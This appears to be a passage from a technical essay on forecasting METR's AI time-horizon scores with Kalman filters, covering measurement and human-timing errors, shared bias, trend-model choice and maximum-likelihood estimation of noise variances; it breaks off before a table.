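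METR has not published a variance for grading errors, but one of its experiments suggests how much they could matter. In its March 2026 study of modelling choices, METR counted every attempt by Opus 4.6 at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, which lowered the estimated horizon from 12 hours to nine. The failures had raised the estimate because METR's success curve comes very close to 100% for short tasks. The curve can fit a few failures there only by becoming shallower, so it falls to 50% at a longer task length. There are no tasks above 30 hours to limit this shift. Wrongly marking some easy tasks as failures could therefore add several hours to the horizon of a strong AI model.

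The choice of curve matters for the same reason. METR tried about a dozen reasonable ways to relate task length to success, including curves that allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular formula. Across these methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. The method that best predicted results on unseen task families gave every AI model the same slope.

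METR's March 2026 correction also concerned the slope. Its fitting procedure had included regularization, a penalty on steep slopes that made all the curves too shallow. The penalty tended to lower the horizons of weak AI models and raise those of strong ones, so it slightly exaggerated growth. Removing it lowered recent horizons by up to 20%, or 0.32 doublings. The published intervals could not reflect this error, because the bootstrap applied the same penalty in every draw.

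### Uncertain human times

The human time for a task is an estimate. METR compared different people's successful times on the same task and concluded that about 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. Measured in doublings of task length, the standard deviation is 1.13 for one attempt and 0.65 for the geometric mean of three. When METR relies on an expert's estimate instead, the standard deviation is 1.51.

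Long tasks are the worst affected, since METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* gives an example from HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks. The contributor had written an easy and a hard version of one task, and METR's data listed the easy version at 18 hours and the hard version at 10.

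METR's bootstrap treats all these times as exact. The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* does too, and says its intervals are too narrow for this reason. In November 2026, ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty in human times when estimating the horizons and found that the intervals widened by 14%. Standard deviations grow in the same proportion, so variances rise by 30%. For Opus 4.6, this raises the measurement variance from 0.86 to 1.12.

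A correction of 14% is modest given how uncertain the individual times are. Errors in different tasks partly cancel, and task lengths in the suite range from seconds to 30 hours, so a task listed at twice its true length is still in roughly the right place in that range. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation ErnestScribbler tried.

Noise in the task times can also push horizons upward. The tasks listed as longest are more likely than most to have overestimated times, just as record scores tend to include good luck. An AI model that solves them gets credit for longer tasks than it has really done. METR estimated this effect with a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). It added artificial noise to the task times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to estimate the horizons without noise. This lowered the horizon for Opus 4.6 by 36%, to 7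 hours 38 minutes. METR is very unsure about this figure and can't rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

The adjustment made little difference for AI models before Opus 4.5. This is a problem for a filter because an error that appears only as AI models reach the end of the suite looks like faster progress, and increasing R does not remove it. A 36% error would equal 0.64 doublings, or two and a half months of drift.

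### Differences between AI models released together

The between-model variance is harder to find in published work, but it can be roughly estimated from METR's scores. The trend hardly moves within a week, so it can't explain a gap between two AI models released in the same week. METR's estimates on its old suite include three such pairs from 2025. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 differed by 0.20 doublings, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 by 0.28, and Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max by 0.74. Half the average squared gap is 0.11.

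Three pairs are very few, and the last one contributes most of this figure. As a check, we can fit a straight line to the scores of the ten AI models in the same table that were released between February and November 2025. These scores scatter around the line with a variance of 0.08. Both figures include some measurement noise, such as the luck of individual runs, so the true between-model variance is probably below 0.1. But METR prioritizes AI models near the frontier, and the scores would scatter more if the table included weaker releases.

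We get R by adding the between-model variance, 0.1, to the variance of each score's measurement error. GPT-5's interval gives 0.27, which rises to 0.35 with the allowance for human times, so R is about 0.45. For Opus 4.6, R is 1.12 plus 0.1, or about 1.2. The running example's R = 1 therefore suits scores near the top of METR's suite but is too high for a typical score from 2025.

This sum has a problem, though. On the old suite, the published intervals of those ten AI models imply an average measurement variance of 0.31. If their errors were independent, the variance of the scores around the line should be at least that large. It is only a quarter of that, which would happen by chance only about one time in 50. Selection may explain part of the gap, but the more important reason is that most of the measurement error is common to all ten models.

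### Errors that every AI model shares

METR tests all the AI models on the same tasks and uses the same human time for a given task for every model. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be unusually easy for AI, every strong AI model scores too high. One of the time horizon paper's main authors wrote in a METR note on its limitations that the error bars for comparisons between AI models are "a bit smaller" than those for individual models, because the models' performance is correlated. METR staff have similarly told critics of the wide intervals that the width comes largely from uncertainty about the task suite, and that differences between AI models are generally significant.

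Suppose each score has a measurement variance of 0.3, of which 0.2 comes from error shared by all the scores and 0.1 from error specific to that score. The standard deviation of one AI model's level is then 0.55 doublings. The shared error cancels in the difference between two AI models, which leaves a variance of 0.1 + 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.45, compared with 0.77 if the errors were fully independent. Shared error makes an average less precise, however, because averaging doesn't reduce it. The mean of twelve scores has a variance of 0.21, compared with 0.025 if the errors were independent.

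METR's change of suite in January 2026 shows that AI models of similar ability share an error. METR lists old and new estimates for five models from 2025, and all five rose, by an average of 0.30 doublings with a standard deviation of only 0.21. Two versions of GPT-4 fell, by 0.63 and 1.24 doublings, so the error need not be the same for much weaker models. The two suites have most of their tasks in common, and an entirely new suite would probably have shifted the scores further.

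Choices about how to time people also produce shared errors. METR ignores failed human attempts, since people often fail for reasons unrelated to the task. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for them raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, or 0.36 to 0.56 doublings. Using the ordinary mean of several people's times instead of the geometric mean would raise the average task length by about 25%, according to METR's note on limitations.

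### Adding a bias state

A Kalman filter can represent a shared error by tracking a second unobserved quantity, the bias b:

yₜ = xₜ + b + eₜ

The trend x moves every month as before, while b stays constant. R now covers only e, the part of the error specific to each score, which was about 0.1 for AI models from 2025. If an analyst takes R from the published intervals, the filter will treat shared error as independent noise in every score and react too weakly to each new one. If the analyst uses the smaller R but leaves out b, the filter's forecast intervals for true capability will be too narrow.

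The analyst has to state in advance how large b might be. ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error in human times, a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings, can serve as a pessimistic standard deviation, which gives a variance of 1.44. Suppose the starting level has a variance of 4 and R is 1. The first score then has a variance of 4 + 1.44 + 1 = 6.44 around its forecast. If the score is one doubling above the forecast, the filter divides the difference in proportion to the variances. It raises the level by 4/6.44 = 0.62 and the bias by 1.44/6.44 = 0.22, and treats the remaining 0.16 as noise.

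More scores do not improve this division. Each one measures the sum x + b, so the filter soon knows the sum well, but a high level with no bias and a lower level with a positive bias predict exactly the same scores. Even with Q = 0 and unlimited data, the variance of the level can't fall below

(4 × 1.44) / (4 + 1.44) = 1.06

which leaves a standard deviation of about one doubling. It stays that high only because the scores contain no information about b, and the estimate of b simply reflects the two starting variances that the analyst chose.

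Separating the two requires evidence about b from outside the series. For errors in human times, METR could ask new experts to repeat a sample of its tasks. If twenty tasks each had one old attempt and one new one, with a standard deviation of 1.13 doublings per attempt, the average gap between old and new times would have a standard deviation of 0.36 doublings. Combining this evidence with the starting value would reduce the uncertainty in b from 1.2 doublings to 0.34. The new experts would have to be the kind of people the forecast refers to, because repeating the tasks with the original pool would not reveal whether the whole pool was slow.

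A forecast of the score itself, such as the horizon that METR will report on its current suite in June, needs no anchor. That score will include the bias too, so the forecaster can track x + b as a single quantity. A forecast about other kinds of work does need an anchor, because the software scores don't show how much horizons differ between domains. According to METR's note on limitations, horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, a gap of 5.3 to 6.6 doublings.

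When the suite changes, the bias changes too, so the filter needs a separate b for each version. AI models scored on both versions can be used to estimate the difference between the two biases, but not the size of either. The five from 2025 put the difference between METR's old and new biases at 0.30 doublings, with a standard error of about 0.1. The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues will also need models scored on both versions. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds open-ended tasks and tasks far longer than those in the original suite. METR researchers graded some of the open-ended tasks themselves, including AI-designed evaluations, none of which they considered useful. Longer tasks should reduce the sampling error for the strongest AI models, but grading by judgement adds a new source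 of error, because two graders may disagree about the same work.

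## Choosing a trend model and running the filter

Besides R, which describes the noise in the scores, the filter needs a rule for how the trend moves from one score to the next. Analysts who agree on every R can still forecast very different horizons for 2030 if they choose different rules.

### Level, drift and slope

The simplest rule is the local level model, in which next month's trend equals this month's plus a random shock:

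xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + wₜ, where wₜ has variance Q

Because the shocks average zero, the best forecast for every future month is the current estimate. This suits a quantity with no particular reason to rise or fall, such as the gap between two companies' flagship AI models.

It does not suit capability. Suppose the trend rises by d every month and a filter without drift has settled down to a constant gain K. Let g be the average amount by which its estimate falls short of the trend after each correction. A month later the trend has risen by d, so the shortfall is g + d. The next correction removes a fraction K of that and leaves (1 − K)(g + d). When the shortfall has stopped changing, this must equal g, which gives

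g = d × (1 − K) / K

The filter therefore runs (1 − K)/K steps behind. At K = 0.2 that is four months, or one doubling in the running example, so the estimate averages four hours when the true horizon is eight. Forecasts are further off because they stay flat while the trend keeps rising. A forecast for a year ahead would be four doublings too low, a factor of 16. A higher gain shortens the lag, to one month at K = 0.5, but then half of every measurement error enters the estimate.

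Adding the drift d to the equation gives the local level model with drift, which removes the lag if d is right but leaves part of it if d is wrong. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the pace at one doubling every three months on 2025 data alone and one every four months on data from 2024 and 2025. If the true pace is one doubling every three months but the filter assumes one every four, its drift is 0.083 doublings a month too low, and with K = 0.2 its estimate settles a third of a doubling too low. This model suits periods when the pace was steady and the analyst has a good estimate of it.

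The local linear trend model makes the pace a second state, the slope s, which the filter estimates along with the level:

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + sₜ + wₜ, where wₜ has variance Q

sₜ₊₁ = sₜ + zₜ, where zₜ has variance Qₛ

A level shock moves the trend once, while a slope shock also changes every later month because the trend continues at the new pace. The model suits a series that spans a change of pace, like the one around the first reasoning models.

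Koopman's lecture slides *Local Level Model* (2016) show how the simpler trend models follow from this one. Setting Qₛ to zero fixes the slope and gives the level with drift. Setting Q to zero and keeping Qₛ gives a smooth curve whose slope changes over time.

With both variances at zero, the trend has no random changes. The slope stays at s₁, so the level in month t is x₁ + (t − 1)s₁, and each score is a point on that straight line plus noise. Only x₁ and s₁ are unknown. If the errors are normal with the same variance, the most likely line is the ordinary regression line, which has the smallest sum of squared errors. Commandeur and Koopman (2007), in *An Introduction to State Space Time Series Analysis*, confirm this on 192 months of British road casualties, where the state-space calculation and classical regression give the same intercept and slope.

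The filter computes the regression line one score at a time, with a gain of (4n − 2)/(n(n + 1)) for the nth score. The gain is 0.29 for the twelfth monthly score and 0.08 for the forty-eighth. Refitting a regression line after each release is therefore equivalent to running this Kalman filter.

### How much flexibility the data support

The local linear trend contains the other two models, but its extra flexibility did not help on the casualty series. Commandeur and Koopman estimated a slope variance of practically zero. They compared the trend models using the Akaike information criterion, which favors a close fit but penalizes each extra parameter (lower is better). The criterion was −0.80 for the straight line, −1.198 for the full local linear trend, −1.208 for a random level with a fixed slope, and lower still for a random level with no slope.

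Annual road deaths in Finland from 1970 to 2003 gave the opposite result. The authors estimated a level variance of practically zero and a slope variance of 0.0015, so the smooth curve described the data best. But in the documentation of statsmodels, a Python library, the same trend model fitted to the same 34 figures has a level variance of 0.0074 and a slope variance of practically zero.

I would not conclude that either program is broken.

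Thirty-four points contain little information about whether a trend moved through level shocks or slope shocks, and the series of AI capability scores are no longer than that. The distinction matters for forecasting because the smooth curve from the slope-shock model extends the most recent pace, while the level-shock model extends the average pace of the whole period.

### Uneven gaps between releases

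AI models come out at irregular intervals. Rounding release dates to months is usually harmless, but the filter can also use the exact gaps between them. *Nowcasting using regression on signatures* (2023) quotes the econometrician Andrew Harvey's observation that a trend model with fixed time steps can handle missing observations but not irregularly spaced ones. Harvey's solution, set out in *The formulation of structural time series models in discrete and continuous time* (1983), is to let the trend move continuously.

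Let δ be the gap in months since the last score. Two matrices then replace the monthly equations. The transition matrix carries the level and slope forward, and the noise matrix holds the variances and covariance of the shocks that build up during the gap. With a semicolon marking the start of the second row, they are

transition = [ 1, δ ; 0, 1 ]

noise = [ δQ + δ³Qₛ/3, δ²Qₛ/2 ; δ²Qₛ/2, δQₛ ]

The top row of the transition matrix sets the new level to the old level plus δ times the slope. In the noise matrix, δQ and δQₛ are the variances of random-walk shocks added up over the gap. The term δ³Qₛ/3 arises because a slope shock keeps moving the level after it happens. A shock that occurs u months before the next score shifts the level by u times its size, which multiplies its variance by u², and integrating u² over the gap gives δ³/3. The covariance term δ²Qₛ/2 arises because the same slope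 shocks move both the level and the slope.

Suppose Qₛ is 0.0003. Over a year, the pace then typically changes by 0.06 doublings a month, enough to turn a doubling time of four months into 3.2 or 5.3 months. The slope is nearly constant over a gap as short as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, which was about two and a half months. Over that gap, the level shocks have a variance of 0.125 and the slope shocks add less than 0.002.

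### The shape of the trend

All of these trend models forecast along a straight line on the logarithmic scale, but METR's data do little to rule out other shapes. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* used item response theory to fit four shapes to the results on METR's current task suite. In the linear version, ability rises at a constant rate. The quadratic version accelerates, the power law can bend either way, and the saturating version is an S-curve with a ceiling.

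The four fitted about equally well. Their scores on a standard measure of how well a statistical model predicts results left out of the fit differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities were almost equally accurate. The forecasts were another matter:

| Trend | One-month horizon (95% interval) | 125-year horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
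| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic trends give dates ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for the 125-year horizon. The post also includes a trend that reaches infinity on a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the starting assumption, so the data contained almost no information about it.

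In a comment on the post, a METR researcher suggested that older results, going back to GPT-2 in 2019, would fit some of these shapes badly. A refit with all the available data narrowed the difference in scores to about three points. It also showed a kink before Claude 3.5 Sonnet that no single smooth curve followed well. Korenblit, a data science student who replied to the post, then fitted two straight lines with a break between them. The break fell in early 2024, and growth after it was more than seven times as fast as before, but the broken line fitted only slightly better than a single line.

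Epoch AI used a stricter test in its study of acceleration. It fitted eight trend shapes to the data up to a given date, measured how well each predicted the following months, then moved the date forward by one observation and repeated. On the three measures that had sped up, two lines gave the best forecasts, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line rising two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch could not settle on a growth rate. On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML, a single line did best.

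Another option is to fit a curve that is about to flatten. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting AI models and put its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, at 6 June 2025. They argue that reasoning is a separate technology that multiplied the abilities of the underlying language models just as those abilities were levelling off, and that progress will plateau without another breakthrough of that size.

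Ge and colleagues disagree with METR partly because they minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. On the raw scale, missing a 138-minute horizon by 10% counts about as much as missing a 14-minute horizon by 100%, so the few newest AI models largely determine the curve. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* shows the S-curve badly missing the next AI model to come out, and ranks it first among examples of people calling the end of an exponential too early. One bad miss does not show that growth will never slow, and Ge and colleagues had presented the curve as evidence that exponential forecasts are fragile, not as a rigorous forecast of their own.

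The form of the trend and the size of its noise are separate choices. Q and Qₛ control how far the trend may stray from its expected path, while the trend equation determines that path. A local linear trend can follow an accelerating series by repeatedly raising its slope, but each forecast still extends the latest slope in a straight line. To forecast continued acceleration, the analyst would have to add a third state for the rate at which the slope changes. Modeling a ceiling would require a nonlinear equation.

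### One step of the filter

Once the trend model is fixed, the filter repeats the same short calculation for every score. For the level with drift, let m be the current estimate and V the variance of its error. The filter first moves both forward by a month, which gives a forecast a with variance P:

a = m + d

P = V + Q

It then compares the forecast with the new score y. The difference is the innovation v, and its variance F includes the noise in the score as well as the uncertainty of the forecast:

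v = y − a

F = P + R

The gain is the share of F that comes from uncertainty about the trend:

K = P / F

Finally, the filter corrects the estimate and its variance, and the results become m and V for the next month:

new m = a + Kv

new V = (1 − K)P = KR

The formula for K comes from combining two independent estimates of the same level, the forecast with error variance P and the score with error variance R. If the score gets weight K and the forecast 1 − K, the combined estimate has error variance (1 − K)²P + K²R. This variance is smallest when (1 − K)P = KR, which means K = P/(P + R). Koopman reaches the same formula by deriving the distribution of the level given the scores so far.

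Suppose the filter in the running example has run long enough for V to settle at 0.2, and it estimates the current horizon at four hours, or 2 doublings above one hour. The forecast for next month is 2.25 doublings, or 4.8 hours, with P = 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. Adding R gives F = 1.25, so K = 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. METR then measures the new AI model at 16 hours, or 4 doublings. The innovation is 1.75, and the filter adds one fifth of it, 0.35, to the forecast. The new estimate is 2.60 doublings, or about 6.1 hours, and its variance is again 0.2.

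A score more than three times the forecast thus raises the estimate by only 27% over what it would have been. That is reasonable given these variances. Innovations have a standard deviation of 1.12 doublings, so a miss of at least 1.75 doublings in either direction should occur in about 12% of months.

The formulas for P, F, K and V don't use the scores, so an analyst could calculate every gain before seeing any data. The filter's uncertainty is the same after a surprising score as after an expected one. If the variances are wrong, the filter won't correct them.

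R can differ from score to score, which changes the gain. With P at 0.25, a score as noisy as GPT-5's (R of about 0.45) gets a gain of 0.36, while one as noisy as Opus 4.6's (R of about 1.2) gets a gain of 0.17.

The local linear trend uses the same steps, with matrices in place of single numbers. *AI-Aided Kalman Filters* (Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formulas. The gain now has two entries, one for the level and one for the slope. No score measures the slope directly, but if the slope estimate was too low, the level forecast was probably too low as well. The filter uses this correlation to correct both. With R = 1, Q = 0.05 and Qₛ = 0.0003, the gains settle at 0.25 for the level and 0.015 for the slope.

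The same 16-hour score would then put the level at 6.5 hours and raise the slope from 0.25 to 0.276 doublings a month, shortening the doubling time from 4 months to 3.6. The two trend models differ little at this point, but their forecasts for a year later are 64 hours with the adjusted slope and about 49 with the fixed drift. If the pace changed permanently, this filter's slope would take about 13 months to reflect half of the change.

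### Starting values, missing scores and smoothing

The filter needs starting values for m and V before the first score. An analyst who knows nothing useful about the starting level usually sets m to any number and makes V very large. Koopman uses ten million times R. The first gain is then almost exactly 1, so the first score replaces the arbitrary m, and V becomes R.

Here are the first four months of the running example from such a start, with no release in the third:

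| Month | Forecast | Score | Gain | New estimate | Variance V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 2 hours | 1.00 | 2.0 hours | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2.4 hours | 4 hours | 0.51 | 3.1 hours | 0.51 |
| 3 | 3.7 hours | no release | none | 3.7 hours | 0.56 |
| 4 | 4.4 hours | 3 hours | 0.38 | 3.8 hours | 0.38 |

Month 3 has no score, so the filter makes no correction. In month 4 the score is lower than the previous estimate, yet the new estimate is slightly higher, because that month's drift of 0.25 doublings outweighs the downward correction of 0.21. Software handles missing scores automatically. *Statistical algorithms for models in state space using SsfPack 2.2* (Koopman, Shephard and Doornik, 1998) describes a package in which the analyst marks a value as missing and the filter skips it. The package also accepts variances that change over time, which a separate R for each score requires.

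A local linear trend needs two scores before it has any estimate of the slope, so the statsmodels example excludes the first two observations when evaluating the fit. Early slope estimates are nearly useless. After two monthly scores with R = 1, the slope has a standard deviation of at least 1.4 doublings a month, while the drift we are looking for is 0.25. After twelve scores, the standard deviation is still at least 0.08. An analyst with a defensible estimate of the pace from older data can start the slope at that value, with a modest variance, and avoid a year of erratic forecasts.

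The filter estimates each month's level using only the scores up to that month. *Linear State-Space Models* (2024), a set of course notes, distinguishes this from smoothing, which estimates a past level from the whole series. The usual smoothing method runs the filter to the end and then works backwards. At each month, it takes the next month's smoothed level, subtracts the filter's original forecast of that level, and adds a fraction V/P of the difference to the earlier month's estimate.

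Suppose the AI model released after the 16-hour one also scores 16 hours. The filter had forecast 7.2 hours and now raises its estimate to 8.5, a change of 0.23 doublings. Smoothing also raises the previous month's estimate, because the second high score is evidence that the first was not all luck. V/P is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8, so that estimate rises by 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.18 doublings, from 6.1 hours to 6.9. In the middle of a long series, smoothing lowers the error variance from 0.2 to 0.11.

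Smoothed estimates are the right choice for describing history, such as identifying the month when progress sped up. They are unsuitable for any test of past forecasts because they use scores that nobody had at the time.

### The steady state

The running example starts with an enormous variance. If every month has a score, the gain falls to 0.51 at the second score, 0.36 at the third, 0.23 at the sixth and 0.202 at the twelfth, and hardly changes after that. It levels off because each new score then removes about as much uncertainty as a month of shocks adds.

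The balance point follows from the formulas above. In the steady state V has the same value every month, and since V = KR, the forecast variance is

P = KR + Q

Rearranging K = P/(P + R) gives a second expression for the same quantity:

P = KR / (1 − K)

Setting the two equal and subtracting KR from both sides leaves Q = K²R/(1 − K). Dividing by R gives

K² / (1 − K) = q

and solving for K gives

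K = (√(q² + 4q) − q) / 2

With q = 0.05, the square root is 0.45 and K is exactly 0.2. Then V = KR = 0.2 and F = V + Q + R = 1.25. The drift doesn't affect these values, so they also hold for the local level model without drift.

Only the ratio q affects the gain. Doubling both R and Q leaves every estimate unchanged, but it doubles all the variances, which widens the forecast intervals by 41%. When q is small, the gain K is close to √q, so cutting q by a factor of ten, from 0.05 to 0.005, lowers K only from 0.2 to 0.07.

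In the steady state, the estimate is a weighted average of all past scores, with the drift since its release added to each. The latest score has weight 0.2, and each earlier score has 80% of the weight of the one after it, giving 0.16, 0.128, and so on. The average age of a score under these weights is (1 − K)/K, or four months, so a filter that leaves out the drift lags the trend by four months.

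### Forecasting several months ahead

To forecast h months ahead, the filter repeats its prediction step h times with no scores to correct it. With a known drift, the central forecast is m + hd and the variance of its error is

V + hQ

From the estimate of 6.1 hours, the forecast for a year later is 2.60 + 3 = 5.60 doublings, or about 49 hours. Its variance is 0.2 + 12 × 0.05 = 0.8, which gives a 95% interval for the trend of 14 to 164 hours. A forecast of the score must also add R, which raises the variance to 1.8 and widens the interval to between 8 and 300 hours. Forecasters who check a trend interval against published scores will find it much too narrow, even if every setting is correct.

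Treating the drift as known understates the forecast variance. Even if every level were measured exactly, random shocks would make the average monthly rise over T months vary around d with a variance of Q/T. An error in the drift is multiplied by h in the forecast, so it adds at least h²Q/T to the forecast variance. With three years of data, it adds at least 0.2 to the variance of a forecast one year ahead and at least 1.8 three years ahead, which nearly doubles the three-year total.

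The reanalysis of METR's data gives a 95% interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months for the doubling time, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.02 doublings a month for the growth rate. The formula Q/T gives nearly twice that for three years of data. One reason is that the reanalysis uses a linear trend, in which individual AI models can deviate from the line but the line itself cannot wander.

In the local linear trend, the slope is uncertain today and will also change in the future. Today's uncertainty contributes h² times the variance of the slope estimate. Future slope shocks contribute about Qₛh³/3, for the same reason as in the noise matrix. There is also a smaller term, 2h times the covariance between the errors in level and slope. The table uses Qₛ = 0.0003 and a filter that has reached its steady state:

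| Months ahead | Variance, known drift | 95% interval | Variance, local linear trend | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.8 | divide or multiply by 3.4 | 2.1 | divide or multiply by 7 |
| 24 | 1.4 | divide or multiply by 5 | 6.4 | divide or multiply by 31 |
| 36 | 2.0 | divide or multiply by 6.8 | 14.1 | divide or multiply by 166 |

At 36 months, uncertainty about today's slope accounts for 6.5 of the forecast variance of 14.1, and future slope shocks account for 4.5. The resulting interval runs from 1/166 of the central forecast to 166 times it, which is too wide to be of much use for planning. But if the pace of progress varies this much, the narrower interval in the second column would understate the uncertainty. Most of the difference between the two intervals comes from a slope variance so small that few series of AI scores are long enough to measure it.

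Even the wide intervals assume that the trend has the right form. In the reanalysis, the quadratic trend reaches a one-month horizon in November 2027, about two years after the last AI model in the data. The linear trend, with a doubling time of 4.3 months, is still 2.3 doublings short at that date and takes another ten months to get there. The 95% interval with known drift extends about 2.3 doublings above its central forecast at the same date. By December 2029, when the quadratic trend reaches 125 years, the gap between the two trends is about seven doublings, but the interval extends only about three. Ho and colleagues found a mild case of the same problem in Epoch's data, where a straight line fitted in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. For forecasts more than about two years ahead, it is better to run the calculation under several trend shapes and report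 each result than to widen the interval around one of them.

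## Fitting the noise variances by maximum likelihood

The running example assumes Q = 0.05 and R = 1, but an analyst with real scores has to choose these values. The scores contain some evidence about both. For any pair of values, the filter forecasts each score and gives a variance for the forecast error, so the analyst can calculate how probable the actual scores were under that pair. The maximum likelihood estimate is the pair that makes them most probable.

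### The likelihood of a series

Scores that share a trend are correlated, so their separate probabilities can't simply be multiplied together. But the probability of the whole series equals the probability of the first score, times that of the second given the first, times that of the third given the first two, and so on. The filter supplies every one of these factors. Given the earlier scores, the next one is normal around the forecast, with variance F. The natural logarithm of its probability density is

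−½ [log(2πF) + v²/F]

where v is the innovation. Adding up these terms gives the log-likelihood of the series:

log L = −½ Σ [log(2πFₜ) + vₜ²/Fₜ]

Larger variances reduce v²/F but raise log F, so the best variances are those that match the misses that occurred. *An Efficient Method for the Joint Estimation of System Parameters* (2022) derives the same criterion for systems with several measurements at a time, and notes that the criterion's expected value is best at the true parameters.

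The log-likelihood can be summed one score at a time because the innovations are independent when the trend model and its variances are right. If one innovation helped predict the next, the forecast could have used it to be more accurate. Computing the likelihood directly would mean writing down the covariance of every score with every other score and inverting the whole matrix. The filter instead goes through the series once and adds one term per score.

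The short series from the previous section, with scores of 2, 4 and 3 hours in months 1, 2 and 4, illustrates the calculation. The first score only sets the level. The second is 0.75 doublings above its forecast, with F = 2.05, and contributes −1.42 to the log-likelihood. Month 3 has no score and contributes nothing. The last score is 0.55 doublings below its forecast, with F = 1.61, and contributes −1.25. The total is −2.67. With Q ten times larger, at 0.5, the total is −2.96. The difference of 0.29 means the scores are only 1.3 times as probable under the smaller Q, so three scores provide almost no information about Q.

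### Scale, starting level and measured errors

A computer could search over Q and R together, but one of them has a direct solution. The gain depends only on the ratio q, so the innovations do too. If the filter runs with R = 1 and Q = q, it produces the right innovations and a set of relative variances f, and the true innovation variances are F = R × f. For a given q, the R that maximises the likelihood is

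R = (1/n) Σ vₜ²/fₜ

where n is the number of innovations in the sum. Putting this value back leaves a function of q alone:

log L = constant − ½ [n log R + Σ log fₜ]

The analyst tries a range of values of q, calculates R for each and keeps the pair with the highest likelihood. *Emperical Study on Various Symmetric Distributions for Modeling Time Series* (2024) fits a random-walk trend to a test series by maximum likelihood and gets variances of 0.0102 for the trend and 1.043 for the observations. Their ratio, q, is 0.0098, so once the filter settles, it moves its estimate by about 9% of each forecast error.

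Statisticians call the very large starting variance from the previous section a diffuse start. Shephard (1993), in *Distribution of the ML Estimator of an MA(1)*, shows that with a diffuse start, the likelihood reduces to that of the month-to-month changes in score. In the filter, this means leaving the first score out of the sum, as in the example above. The other option, treating the unknown starting level as one more parameter and choosing the value that fits best, makes the estimate of Q much worse, for reasons explained below. An unknown drift can also have a diffuse start, as a slope with Qₛ = 0. The sum then begins with the third score.

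Measured errors enter through F. If each score has its own measurement variance s², the filter uses

Fₜ = Pₜ + sₜ² + B

where B is the variance between AI models, and the search runs over Q and B. With P at 0.25 and B at 0.1, a miss of one doubling adds 2.0 to the sum of v²/F if the score is as precise as o3's, but only 0.8 if it is as noisy as that of Claude Opus 4.6. A bad forecast of a noisy score therefore counts for less. The shortcut for R no longer applies, because the published variances fix the scale. It still works if the analyst trusts only their relative sizes, for example that one score is six times as noisy as another.

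### Why a short series says so little about Q

The month-to-month changes show where the evidence about Q comes from. Each change has a variance of Q + 2R, as before. Two neighbouring changes share the error of the score between them, with opposite signs, so their covariance is −R and their correlation, the lag-one autocorrelation, is

−R / (Q + 2R)

If the trend had no random movement (Q = 0), the autocorrelation between successive monthly changes would be exactly −0.5. It is −0.488 in the running example and −0.40 with Q ten times larger. With 25 monthly releases there are 24 changes, and the sample autocorrelation has a standard error of about 0.15. This is larger than the 0.09 gap between the two values, so we can't use the sample autocorrelation to distinguish them. It would take more than 20 years of monthly releases for the gap to equal two standard errors.

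The likelihood does better because it uses correlations at every lag, and a wandering trend is clearest over long stretches. But 25 releases are still too few to estimate Q precisely. When the true Q is 0.05, a typical series from the running example is about three times as probable under that value as under Q = 0.5, and about twice as probable as under Q = 0. A 95% interval based on the likelihood would normally include both 0 and 0.5, since it excludes only values that make the scores less than about one-seventh as probable as the best value does.

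Shephard's paper also has a formula for the precision of the estimate in long series. With n month-to-month changes, the variance of the estimated q is close to

(q² + 4q)^(3/2) / ((1 − K) n)

For q = 0.05, K = 0.2 and n = 24, the standard error is 0.069, which is larger than q itself. Reducing the standard error to half of q would take about 15 years of monthly scores. The formula also assumes that the estimates follow a bell curve, and Shephard found that they do so only when the sample is substantial.

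The noise variances are harder to estimate for the local linear trend, which has two process variances. This is probably why two programs produced different fits to the same 34 years of Finnish road deaths, one with level shocks and the other with slope shocks. If the likelihood is nearly flat, small differences in how software initializes the filter can move the maximum a long way.

### Estimates of exactly zero

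The estimate of Q can be exactly zero even when the true Q is positive. No positive Q produces a lag-one autocorrelation below −0.5. If the sample value is −0.55, only a negative Q would match it, and a variance can't be negative, so the closest fit is Q = 0. In the running example, the expected autocorrelation is −0.488 and the standard error is about 0.15, so the sample value falls below −0.5 in nearly half of all series. The likelihood uses more information than this one autocorrelation and peaks at Q = 0 less often, but still often enough to matter.

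Economists call this the pile-up problem, because the estimates pile up at zero. Shephard and Harvey (1990) showed in *On the Probability of Estimating a Deterministic Component* that how often this happens depends heavily on how the analyst treats the starting level. If the true Q is zero, a long series gives an estimate of exactly zero 66% of the time with a diffuse start and 96% of the time with a fitted starting level. Fitting the level makes the data look closer to a constant trend than they are, much as dividing a sum of squares by n instead of n − 1 makes a variance estimate too small.

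An estimate of zero is correct when Q really is zero. In 1998 Stock and Watson, in *Median Unbiased Estimation of Coefficient Variance in a Time-Varying Parameter Model*, calculated how often it occurs when Q is positive. The answer depends on the number of observations times the square root of q. For the running example, their results translate as follows:

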